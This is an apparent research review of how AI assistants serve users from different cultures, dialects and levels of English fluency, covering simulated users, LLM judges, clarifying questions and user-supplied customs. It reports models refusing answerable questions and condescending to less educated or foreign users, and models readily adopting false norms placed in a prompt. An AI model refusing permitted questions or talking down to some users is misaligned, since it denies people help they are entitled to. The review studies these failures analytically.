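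### How well simulated users stand in for people

Most tests of agents involve no people at all. A language model reads the customer's instructions and plays the customer, which is cheap and easy to repeat. To check this practice, Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success with people and with simulated customers. They first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from no successes in five runs to five in five. For each group of people, they then calculated

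mismatch = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A mismatch of zero would mean that the simulation predicted the agent's success with people perfectly at every level.

Among participants aged 18 to 34, the mismatch was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of the African American dialect. Simulated customers predicted results best for the group the agent served best. These findings are connected because every comparison used the same simulated customers. The agent succeeded with them half the time, so a group with a much lower success rate was bound to show a large mismatch.

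For Americans as a whole, the average success rate of 45.2% was not far from the simulated 50%, but it hid errors in opposite directions that cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this would happen even with a perfect simulation, because the agent may fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. But every group did tasks from the same set, so bad luck in the five runs doesn't explain why the mismatch was larger for some groups.

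Telling the model whom to imitate does not reliably reduce the mismatch. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the mismatch fell by 7.9 points for Indians, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans, and barely changed for Nigerians.

A larger comparison suggests that simulated users make an agent's work too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time with one. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while a person might write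 only that they need help with a return.

If simulated users say more than real ones, the assistant has to guess less about what they want. Tests that use simulated users will then understate how much the assistant's assumptions about the user affect its answers. The participants in this second study came from one mostly English-speaking American population, so the study doesn't show whether the problem is worse for other communities.

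The participants also rated the help they got, and their ratings often disagreed with the automatic check of the database. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of check, so their success rates may not match how their own participants would have rated the help.

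### Advice that depends on unstated customs

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with customs, but its users are invented. They come from 58 subgroups in ten parts of East and Southeast Asia, including Ainu in Japan, Uyghur Muslims in China and Tamil Hindus in Malaysia. They ask for practical help with matters such as weddings, money, food and housing. In one conversation, an uncle on a small pension in Sumatra asks how much cash to give at his nephew's wedding in a Batak church.

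Each conversation has three parties:

- The simulated user, played by GPT-5 mini, has a set of goals and reveals details over several messages.
- The assistant sees only the chat, so it has to work out the relevant customs, much as models had to work out a user's country in CAPRI.
- The judge, also GPT-5 mini, sees the whole conversation along with a list of taboos, unsafe suggestions and requirements for a good answer.

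Tan and colleagues tested 18 models in 14,610 conversations each, half in English and half in a main language of the region. The judge rated the assistant's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.73. GPT-5 mini scored highest at 4.28, followed by GPT-5.4 at 4.11, and Mistral Small scored lowest at 3.25. According to the judge, the average model avoided every listed taboo and unsafe suggestion in 81.2% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 did so in 91.0%.

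Scores differed much less between subgroups than between models. For GPT-5 mini, the best- and worst-served subgroups were 0.165 points apart, while the best and worst models were more than a full point apart. Tan and colleagues describe the lower scores for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims as systematic, which is a strong claim for such a small gap. Each subgroup accounts for about 250 of GPT-5 mini's conversations, and ratings vary a good deal between conversations. By a rough calculation, chance alone would put the best and worst of 58 equally served subgroups about 0.12 points apart. However, related communities share the low scores, which is somewhat harder to explain by chance.

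The effect of language depended on the model. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in the regional language than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 and some others scored lower. But the regional language was often not the community's own. The Ainu users wrote in Japanese, the Uyghurs in Mandarin and the Ilocanos of the Philippines in Filipino, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models work in low-resource languages.

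### Can the judge tell good advice from bad?

To check the judge, Tan and colleagues recruited 42 people from the relevant regions and collected three human ratings for each of 1,250 conversations. The judge came within one point of the average human rating 90.1% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach on this measure because most ratings are close together. A judge that gave every answer a 4 for helpfulness would come within one point of almost 99% of the ratings that GPT-5 mini gave itself.

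The judge's errors also varied by region. It scored conversations set in Vietnam 0.45 points lower than the human raters did, and those set in Japan 0.09 points higher. This regional difference is about three times the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, so it could easily create or hide such a gap. The human raters were also judging someone else's conversation, in which the assistant had received the hidden information. They could tell whether the advice looked sensible, but not whether it would have helped them.

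An example in *CultureConverse* shows how a list of taboos can mislead a judge. A Christian woman in Malaysian Borneo wants to repay a neighbour who had her over for dinner and brought *tuak*, a rice wine. The assistant suggests giving a small jar of *tuak* in return. The judge gave this advice the lowest rating for harmlessness, because alcohol could offend Muslims in a mixed village. But the neighbour had brought *tuak* first, so it was probably a safe gift.

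The warning about simulated users is especially relevant here. The same model plays the user and grades the advice, so if it has little information about the Ainu, the simulated user and the grader will probably share its mistakes. The model may produce an Ainu user who behaves like any other Japanese person, then give a good grade to advice that would suit that person. A small gap between subgroups could therefore mean that assistants serve them equally well or that the test can't tell them apart. Tan and colleagues supplied passages from Wikipedia and a list of 962 taboos to reduce this risk, but Wikipedia has less information on thinly documented communities. They acknowledge that conversation quality is less consistent for minority groups.

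Simulated users may also reveal too much. When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the hidden information, its average rating rose by only 0.13 points, and the share of conversations that avoided every taboo and unsafe suggestion rose by 5.5 percentage points. The model may be good at inferring customs in these settings, or the simulated users may have already told it most of what it needed.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether their conversations could improve smaller models. They fine-tuned two models with eight billion parameters on 27,860 conversations in which GPT-5 mini, with access to the hidden information, had received top marks. Llama 3.1's rating rose from 3.03 to 3.10 in English and from 2.46 to 2.55 in the regional languages. The rating of SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model, rose from 2.83 to 2.88 in English and from 2.76 to 2.79 in the regional languages.

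These gains are tiny, and because each rating comes from 500 conversations, the smallest could be due to chance. In English, Llama 3.1 became more helpful by 0.36 points but slightly less honest and less harmless. On seven sets of multiple-choice questions, which did not use this judge, average accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 0.5 for SEA-LION. Tan and colleagues regard the results as a sign that the approach is feasible, not as evidence of a large or consistent benefit.

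### The same question from different people

A model can also give some users worse answers to questions it is able to answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024; AAAI conference, 2026), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed short profiles of invented users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The profiles varied the user's education, command of English and country. One was of Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote "I speak English but not fancy, yes?"

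GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when there was no profile. A further experiment changed only education and country in the profiles and kept the wording as similar as possible. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Profile | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
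|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| US, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Only Claude clearly fits the pattern in the title. Its accuracy fell a little for less educated Americans and by 26 points for less educated Iranians, but hardly at all for educated Iranians. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama's fell sharply with every profile, including the educated American's, so the presence of a profile seems to have caused the drop, regardless of its content.

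Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user profile. It named nuclear bombs when asked which bombs release the most heat, but declined to discuss the subject with a less educated Russian user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users.

These failures came from unequal treatment rather than missing knowledge, since Claude gave other users the right answers. The questions were about general science, so more text about Iranian or Russian life would not obviously have helped.

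The profiles probably exaggerate the problem. Language models wrote most of the profiles for less educated users, and the researchers acknowledge that such profiles can be caricatures. The wording also affected the results. Claude got 69.3% of the science questions right with one pair of profiles for less educated Iranians and about 80% with another. Some of its replies suggest that it mistook the user's profile for a role it should play. When a villager asked about investing, it answered in broken English that people in "my village" don't worry about such complicated matters.

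### Newer models

All three of those models are now old, and later studies have retested only parts of the result. Haq and Saldías compared stating an identity with signalling it through dialect, using two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked the models to complete Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American Vernacular English with no stated identity, refusals fell almost to zero. Those answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

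This result can be consistent with the finding that speakers of the same dialect got less help with their shopping, because an agent can be willing to help and still exchange the wrong item. Haq and Saldías also wrote the dialect themselves, with help from a language model, and used it only in a one-sentence instruction, while the shoppers wrote whole conversations. Haq and Saldías did not vary education or command of English, the traits that had mattered most in the earlier study.

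User profiles that have nothing to do with the question can still reduce accuracy in newer models. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports drops of up to 4.3% on tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Models sometimes included irrelevant personal details in their explanations or turned a factual answer into personal advice. OpenAI's models were less prone to this than Google's Gemini models. Assistants that remember details about their users could therefore make these mistakes even when nobody has typed a profile.

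The best recent evidence on how command of English affects the help users get comes from *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), which tested 34 open models on 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing. The variants differed in features of fluency such as spelling, vocabulary and organisation. The least fluent requests received substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they tended to match the vocabulary and style of the request. Someone who asks for help with a letter because their English is weak may therefore get a worse letter than a fluent writer would.

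## Can the assistant make up for thin knowledge by asking?

An assistant that knows little about a user's community can ask the user a clarifying question before it acts, rather than guess what the request means. Before advising a mourner, for example, it could ask whether guests at the family's funerals usually bring cash or food. But questions take up the user's time, and an assistant that asked about everything would be useless.

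### When a question is worth its cost

If the user's reply would settle the matter, an assistant should ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of the error > cost of the question.

In the invented funeral example, 90% of guests in the user's community bring cash, but the model assigns a 20% probability to cash and 80% to food. Suppose a wrong answer does 100 points of harm and a question does 25. By the model's estimate, answering "food" has a 20% chance of being wrong and an expected harm of 20 points, so it answers without asking. The true chance of being wrong is 90%, so answering does these users 90 points of harm on average, compared with 25 for asking.

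A poor prior therefore makes both the answer and the decision about whether to ask worse. An assistant with accurate information about the community wouldn't ask either, because its answer, "cash", would be wrong only 10% of the time. Since neither assistant asks, the user can't tell from the lack of a question which one has the right information.

Weak evidence can be enough to make the misinformed model ask. With these penalties, it asks whenever it gives both cash and food a probability above 25%. This happens when a cue is between about 1.3 and 12 times as likely if the answer is cash as it is if the answer is food. The remark that the family will write down each gift was ten times as likely if the answer is cash, so it would prompt a question, provided the model recognised it as a cue.

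The simple rule is a special case of a more general one. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

(best expected outcome after the reply, averaged over possible replies) − (best expected outcome now).

A question is worth asking if the average improvement it would bring to the answer outweighs the trouble of asking. A reply that wouldn't change the answer adds nothing to that average, even if it reveals a lot about the user. The average is taken over the replies that the assistant expects, so it also depends on the assistant's prior beliefs. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that people follow a similar rule and ask most when they are unsure and a mistake would be serious.

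*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses simulation to estimate how useful a question would be. A language model lists things the user might want, simulates the user's reply to a possible question, and scores the action that would follow. In a test of household planning with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences. A model from other researchers, fine-tuned to decide when to ask, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did slightly better than one that always asked.

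Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort. Reasoning helped models in the CAPRI experiment apply their knowledge of a user's country, but it evidently doesn't make models more likely to check with the user.

### How often models ask

Models rarely ask for clarification, even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 had more than one valid reading. The start date of *MasterChef Junior* in 2018, for example, differs between the United States and Britain. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked for an answer, they nearly always gave one. The two Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

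The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is real but probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success at spotting ambiguity came from overusing that label. The other prompt included an instruction to answer, which discouraged questions. All ten models are also old now, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

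Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they asked clarifying questions even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question has an answer. This could be a particular problem for small communities. A search for funeral customs will mostly return passages about well-documented places, which could make the model less likely to ask whether they apply to the user's community.

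Models also stop asking too soon in longer conversations. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 dialogues with simulated users, some of whom were vague, contradicted themselves or wandered off the subject. The models tended to answer before they had enough information, and their decisions got worse as the dialogues went on. Luo and colleagues say that premature answers do most harm to users with little knowledge of the subject or little digital experience, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

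### Training models to ask

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers and gives no credit for admitting doubt. Several groups have changed these rewards, with large effects.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a test that turns ordinary exam questions into conversations, and a separate method for training models to ask. For the test, a language model removes important details from a question and lists what it removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The model being tested can then ask for the missing details. Another model plays the user, reveals only what the tested model asks for, and marks the final answer.

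The same setup provides the rewards for training:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1 |
| Gives a correct final answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong final answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

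Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with these rewards. On questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model without this training, obtained every detail in only 12.4% of cases but still answered 56.7% correctly, so a capable model could often answer correctly without all the details.

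Better questions probably explain only part of the gain in accuracy. The trained model also improved on the original, complete exam questions, where it didn't need to ask anything. Its average score over the four exams rose from about 56% to 74%. The rise in the share of details it obtained is better evidence that it learned to ask.

Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, it asked for clarification on 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. These percentages are rough, because the published rates are all consistent with a set of only 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones.

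Pranav M R and colleagues used a similar method for requests to generate pictures. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, based on a model with eight billion parameters, questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. Its reward was the share of hidden details included in its final description.

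When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of these details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it had to write the description without asking questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking. It recovered less when it could decide when to stop asking, because it stopped too early.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people, who looked at a photograph, described it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. Their answers brought the final picture closer to the photograph, and a similarity score rose about twice as much with the trained assistant as with the untrained one. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. This is the best evidence that such training helps real users, but they were describing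 a photograph in front of them, which is much easier than describing a custom they may know only vaguely.

Little of this research deals with culture. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to decide whether to ask a question about a picture, lists cultural background as one of five kinds of missing context. The other two studies use exam questions and photographs to give a model practice in noticing missing facts, but it is unclear how well this transfers to customs.

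### Giving several answers at once

An assistant can also cover several readings of a question instead of asking the user which one they meant. It could tell the mourner that guests bring cash in some communities and food in others, and describe each custom. The user can then pick the relevant part without replying.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to do this, with a limit of about five readings. One request asks for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, where the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model states each reading and answers it. Its reward depends on the type of request:

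- For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of accepted answers that the model gives.
- For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct. One correct answer earns 1, and adding a needless second answer cuts this to 0.5.

The trained model gave every accepted answer to 61.0% of ambiguous questions about a passage of text, compared with 45.5% for the same model with instructions alone. For ambiguous database requests, the figure rose from 3.8% to 74.1%. The trained model still gave needless answers to clear questions about a text. Only about 41% of its answers to those questions matched the accepted one, the same as before training.

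This approach suits a choice between two or three readings better than a choice among hundreds of local customs. The ambiguous questions in these tests had just over two accepted answers on average. Saparina and Lapata say clarifying questions may work better when a question has many more answers.

The training method could be useful for culture because it needs only a set of accepted answers, which annotators produce when they disagree. If people from many communities answered the funeral question, their answers would teach the model that customs differ. But if all the annotators came from places where guests bring food, the question would count as clear. A model that also mentioned cash would lose half its reward, so the training would discourage the answer a minority user needs.

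### Distinctions the model doesn't make

An assistant can ask "cash or food?" only if it knows that cash is a possible answer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, distinguish the readings a question allows from those a particular model knows enough to answer. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which could refer to the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) or the 2016 one (Scarlett Johansson). A model that has learned about only one of the films has no reason to ask which one the user means.

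Tang and colleagues propose that a model should ask for clarification if it can answer two or more readings of a question, answer directly if it can answer only one, and say "I don't know" if it can answer none. In their experiments, larger models could answer more of the valid readings, but even the strongest could answer far fewer than existed. The rule makes good use of what a model knows, but it can't detect readings the model has no answer for, so a user whose community the model has never learned about may get a direct answer meant for someone else.

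The simulation method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues has the same weakness. A language model proposes the things a user might want, and the calculation ignores anything it leaves out. An assistant that had listed only flowers and food would therefore assign no value to asking about cash.

An open question partly avoids this problem. A model can ask "Does the family follow any particular customs?" if it knows only that funeral customs differ, which it can learn from text about other communities. Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases by counting only the readings that a model can answer, so their results don't show how often a model could recognise that customs vary without being able to say how.

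Asking can make up for thin knowledge when the user is able to describe the custom, because the assistant then needs little further knowledge. But someone who asks what to bring to a funeral can often name the community without knowing what its members expect. The assistant must then already have information about that community, so the name may not help if the community is thinly documented.

The decision rule can allow for this by including the chance that the reply settles the matter. If it doesn't, the assistant learns nothing and still answers "food". With a true error rate of 90% and the same penalties as before, a question is worth asking only if that chance is above 28%. It could easily be lower when the question is about a community that the model has barely read about.

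Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, also argue in general terms that asking helps when the intent is unclear and the model has the knowledge to use the reply. To test how much a reply helps with uncommon interpretations, they gave GPT-3 ambiguous trivia questions, first alone and then with a clarifying question and the user's reply. In one version of the test, interpretations appeared about as often as people intend them, while in the other, every valid interpretation counted equally, which gave rare ones more weight.

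| How readings were weighted | Correct without clarification | Correct with clarification |
|---|---|---|
| By how often people intend them | 51.8% | 61.8% |
| Equally | 22.7% | 40.8% |

Clarification helped more when rare readings had more weight, but accuracy was still 21 points lower than for typical readings. Two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern. Users with uncommon intentions may therefore benefit most from clarifying questions but still get worse answers. The models are very old. The researchers also wrote the questions with a system that had access to all the valid readings, so the table shows only how the models perform when the right question is supplied to them.

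### Who pays for the questions

Even an assistant with accurate priors can treat a minority badly by following the decision rule. Suppose one in ten users needs the answer "cash", the rest need "food", and nothing in the request tells them apart. Answering "food" carries an average penalty of 10 per user, while asking carries a penalty of 25, so the assistant doesn't ask. This policy has the lowest average penalty, but every mistake affects the same tenth of users. Zhang and Choi give the example that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. Assuming the larger city is sensible, but it is always wrong for the people who mean the smaller one.

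A designer could instead limit how badly the assistant serves any one group, and accept more questions for everyone. Or the assistant could ask only users whose requests contain unfamiliar cues. That would spare the majority, but people from small communities would have to answer questions that others never see. Being asked is still much better for the mourner, with a loss of 25 instead of an average of 90. Over hundreds of requests, though, these users would spend far more time explaining themselves than others would.

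The effort of answering questions also depends on how easily someone can reply. In the trial with photographs, people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words, though rounds took about seven minutes instead of nine. The participants were all native English speakers, and someone who writes slowly in English might well have preferred five short questions to three long ones.

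Developers can tell an agent how valuable a user's time is. *LHAW* (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the person it could ask. The agent completed less of its work when that person was described as a busy executive it should hardly ever interrupt than when it could consult a supervisor, but each question to the executive helped more. An assistant could adjust to a user's language or patience in the same way, although it would first need to know about them.

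A search of recent preprints found no trial in which people from small or minority communities answered an assistant's clarifying questions. The closest evidence comes from interviews about voice assistants. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh for *Designing for Harm Reduction*, all of whom had had bad experiences with assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Most had more than one language or culture, most were students, and many identified as Indian.

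The participants already did extra work to make themselves understood. Some imitated an American accent or deliberately mispronounced their relatives' names. One tried and failed to add Indian spices to his online shopping cart, using both their English and Hindi names, and wondered whether he needed accent training. Another asked, "Why is convenience only allowed for some people?" To people with this experience, being asked to explain themselves again may feel like more of that work.

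Wenzel and Kaufman also had participants write the messages they would like to hear after a misunderstanding. The participants wanted short exchanges in which the assistant asked only about the part it had missed, for example the time of a reminder. Several suggested that it offer options, such as 10 a.m. or 10 p.m., so they wouldn't have to repeat the whole request. In many of the messages, the assistant also apologised or took the blame, as in "I might have misheard you".

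These preferences are hard to combine with open questions. Users can answer faster when given options, but the assistant has to know the right ones to offer, which an open question doesn't require. A reasonable compromise is to offer the most likely options and add "or something else?", so that most users can choose quickly and others can correct the list. The study is suggestive at best about misunderstood customs, because the participants only imagined their ideal messages and their complaints were mostly about speech recognition.

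### Questions that offend

Some questions can do harm even if they are quick to answer. Several of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants disliked the idea of an assistant remarking on their cultural heritage, which they saw as an invasion of privacy or as insincere coming from a large company. They were reacting to friendly comments, not questions, but "Are you Indian?" could easily cause the same discomfort, especially if the assistant seemed to have guessed from a name. If the guess were wrong, the assistant would also have stereotyped the user.

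Asking about the situation is usually safer than asking about the person. An assistant that asks "Do guests at this funeral usually give money?" learns what it needs without making the user state an ethnicity or religion. The question also works for someone attending a funeral in another community, or whose family has dropped the custom. Questions that touch on identity can also be welcome. When one participant mixed two languages in one command, he wanted the assistant to offer to switch to the other language. The offer responds to something he has just done and is useful even if he declines it.

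A user's answer to a clarifying question can be as indirect as the original request. An assistant that misreads a polite refusal or *taarof* in the request will probably misread it in the answer too, and may then be more confident in its misreading than before it asked.

### Stating the assumption

An assistant can answer and state its assumptions instead of asking. It could tell the mourner that guests at many American funerals bring food, and that this advice may be wrong if the family follows other customs. The user can read this in a few seconds and needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brings no benefit when users can easily correct an answer.

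Stating the assumption also helps when the assistant's prior is poor. Suppose reading the extra sentence takes 2 units of effort and correcting the assistant takes 25, the same as answering a question. The table compares the options for the funeral, assuming a correction or reply always leads to the right advice.

| What the assistant does | Cost the model expects | True cost for this community |
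|---|---|---|
| Answers "food" | 20 | 90 |
| Asks first | 25 | 25 |
| Answers "food" and states its assumption; users notice every error | 7 | 24.5 |
| The same, but users notice half the errors | 14.5 | 58 |

The assistant does best to state its assumption, judging by its own mistaken estimate, whether users notice all its errors or only half. For the community, stating the assumption is as good as asking if users notice every error, and still far better than an answer that leaves the assumption unstated if they notice half. The assistant can make this better choice without suspecting that it is wrong, but it will ask a question only if it has enough doubt to justify the trouble.

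The assistant's stated assumption has to be specific to be useful. The phrase "at many American funerals" lets readers tell whether the advice applies to them, even if they don't know what their own community expects, while a general warning that customs vary does not. Readers who don't know still have to find out what to bring, and an assistant with no information about their community can only suggest asking a relative.

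## Can users supply the missing context themselves?

Users can tell an assistant facts about their situation or customs. For example, a mourner who has asked a relative what to bring can tell the assistant the answer. This user-supplied context could solve much of the problem, because members of small communities have the knowledge that models lack. But it works only if models act on what users write, and it is risky if they accept everything.

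In a test in Bengali, models answered questions much more accurately when the prompt included the missing fact. Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Folklore*, collected 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia and had a language model write a question about each. About 44% of the terms concerned Bengali culture, including its food, religion and films. Six models answered 27% to 38% of all the questions correctly without help, and 66% to 86% when the prompt included a passage about the term.

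This gain is close to a best case. Each question was paired with the passage it came from, which usually contained the answer. For example, one question was what Hindus call the images that represent their gods, and its passage defined *murti* as an idol or statue of a god. Ordinary users don't write encyclopedia entries for an assistant. They also want it to act on a custom, which is harder than repeating the custom's name.

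### Which facts help most

CultureLens, a test introduced in *The Culture Within*, provides the most detailed evidence on how models act on statements about customs. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and draw on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to social customs. For each norm in the guide, a language model wrote a short scene, a false norm that contradicts the real one, and two possible responses. In one scene set in Indonesia, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. Hosts there don't usually open gifts straight away, so the host should put it aside.

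The researchers gave the scenes, in English, to three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B. Each prompt contained one of eight combinations of information. Two other models judged whether the advice fitted the documented norm, without seeing what the advising model had been given. They agreed with human raters about 86% of the time and tended to be stricter. The table shows the percentage of free-text answers that fitted the norm.

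| Information given with the scene | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| Norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and value | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and norm | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

A value here is a general priority, such as not offending others. The rows that include a value aren't directly comparable with the rest, because only 3,495 scenes came with one. On those scenes, the country alone gave 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4%, so a value alone was no more useful overall than a country alone.

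Giving the country and the value together worked better than giving either alone, because the value indicated which of the country's customs mattered. When the prompt asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, books and long walks. With the relevant value added, it put visiting family first. Models given only a value chose the right response from two options 82% to 94% of the time, but produced it much less often when writing their own advice.

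Prompts that gave both the country and the norm are the closest to a user explaining a custom, and they worked more than 92% of the time. In CCBENCH, GPT-5.2 succeeded only 22% of the time, even with the user's customs stated outright. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since a CultureLens question is directly about the custom in the prompt, while in CCBENCH the model had to identify which customs were relevant. Users may therefore have to explain both the custom and why it matters to their request.

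### Explaining more from outside the English-speaking world

Without added information, the models' answers fitted the norms of English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

The researchers read 45 of the default answers that both judges had found wrong for other countries. All but one recommended specific behaviour that conflicted with the local norm, and the advice consistently followed the etiquette of a direct, punctual and egalitarian workplace. One answer called a fifteen-minute delay unprofessional, and another advised using a colleague's first name.

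The researchers also measured how far a model's internal state moved when the prompt named a country. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, so without a named country, a model was already in roughly the state it would be in for an American scene. Naming a country also tended to improve answers more when it moved the state further, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are consistent with the internal default causing the worse answers, but they don't establish that it does.

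This default can lead a model to dispute a user's own account. When a norm from outside the five English-speaking countries differed from a model's default, the model followed the norm 61% to 67% of the time if the prompt didn't name the country, and 88% to 92% of the time if it did. Qwen, for example, described a Saudi gesture for "come here" as incorrect or even rude, but endorsed it when the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia.

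Someone asking about a funeral in their own town has little reason to name their country, and for a Cherokee user, naming the United States would point the model towards the wrong customs. CultureLens treats each country as one culture, so it can't show whether naming a smaller community would make a model more likely to treat that community's customs as credible.

### When the account is wrong

The models followed a false norm almost as readily as a true one. When the prompt contained a false norm, their advice matched the real custom less often than when they had no information. In the two-option version, they chose correctly 29% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

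It is fairer to compare only norms that contradicted what the model would otherwise have advised. When the country was named, Llama and Gemma each adopted 85% of these norms if they were true, but Llama also adopted 74% of the false ones and Gemma 77%. Qwen adopted 85% of the true norms and only 49% of the false ones. Llama and Gemma's high scores with a true norm are therefore weak evidence of cultural understanding, because they come mostly from a tendency to follow any norm in the prompt.

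The researchers tested whether the false norm had replaced the models' knowledge or only overridden it. In a language model, a mechanism called attention lets later words in the prompt draw on earlier ones. The researchers blocked attention to the false norm and left the rest of the prompt intact. They then compared scenes that a model had answered correctly when given only the country as context to scenes that it had not.

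| Scenes | Model | Correct with the false norm | Correct with the norm blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from country alone | Llama | 25.5% | 88.9% |
| Correct from country alone | Gemma | 17.6% | 85.7% |
| Wrong from country alone | Llama | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Wrong from country alone | Gemma | 7.0% | 25.8% |

Blocking the false norm restored most of the answers that the models could give without it, but few others. The models had retained the right information but hadn't used it. Qwen's design rules out this method, so the researchers instead overwrote its internal record of the false norm in an early layer. This raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 93.4% on the scenes it could answer correctly without the false norm.

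The norm affected the answer mainly in the middle layers of the network. In Llama, blocking it in four of the 32 layers had 73% of the effect of blocking it in all of them. True norms took effect at the same depth as false ones, and the researchers conclude that the models do little to check a stated norm against their stored knowledge of the country.

Models still resisted false norms more often when they could answer correctly given only the country; the odds were more than three times as high. Across the 75 countries, models tended to accept false norms most often for the countries where they were least accurate on their own. If this pattern extends to smaller communities, models will be most likely to accept false claims about those communities.

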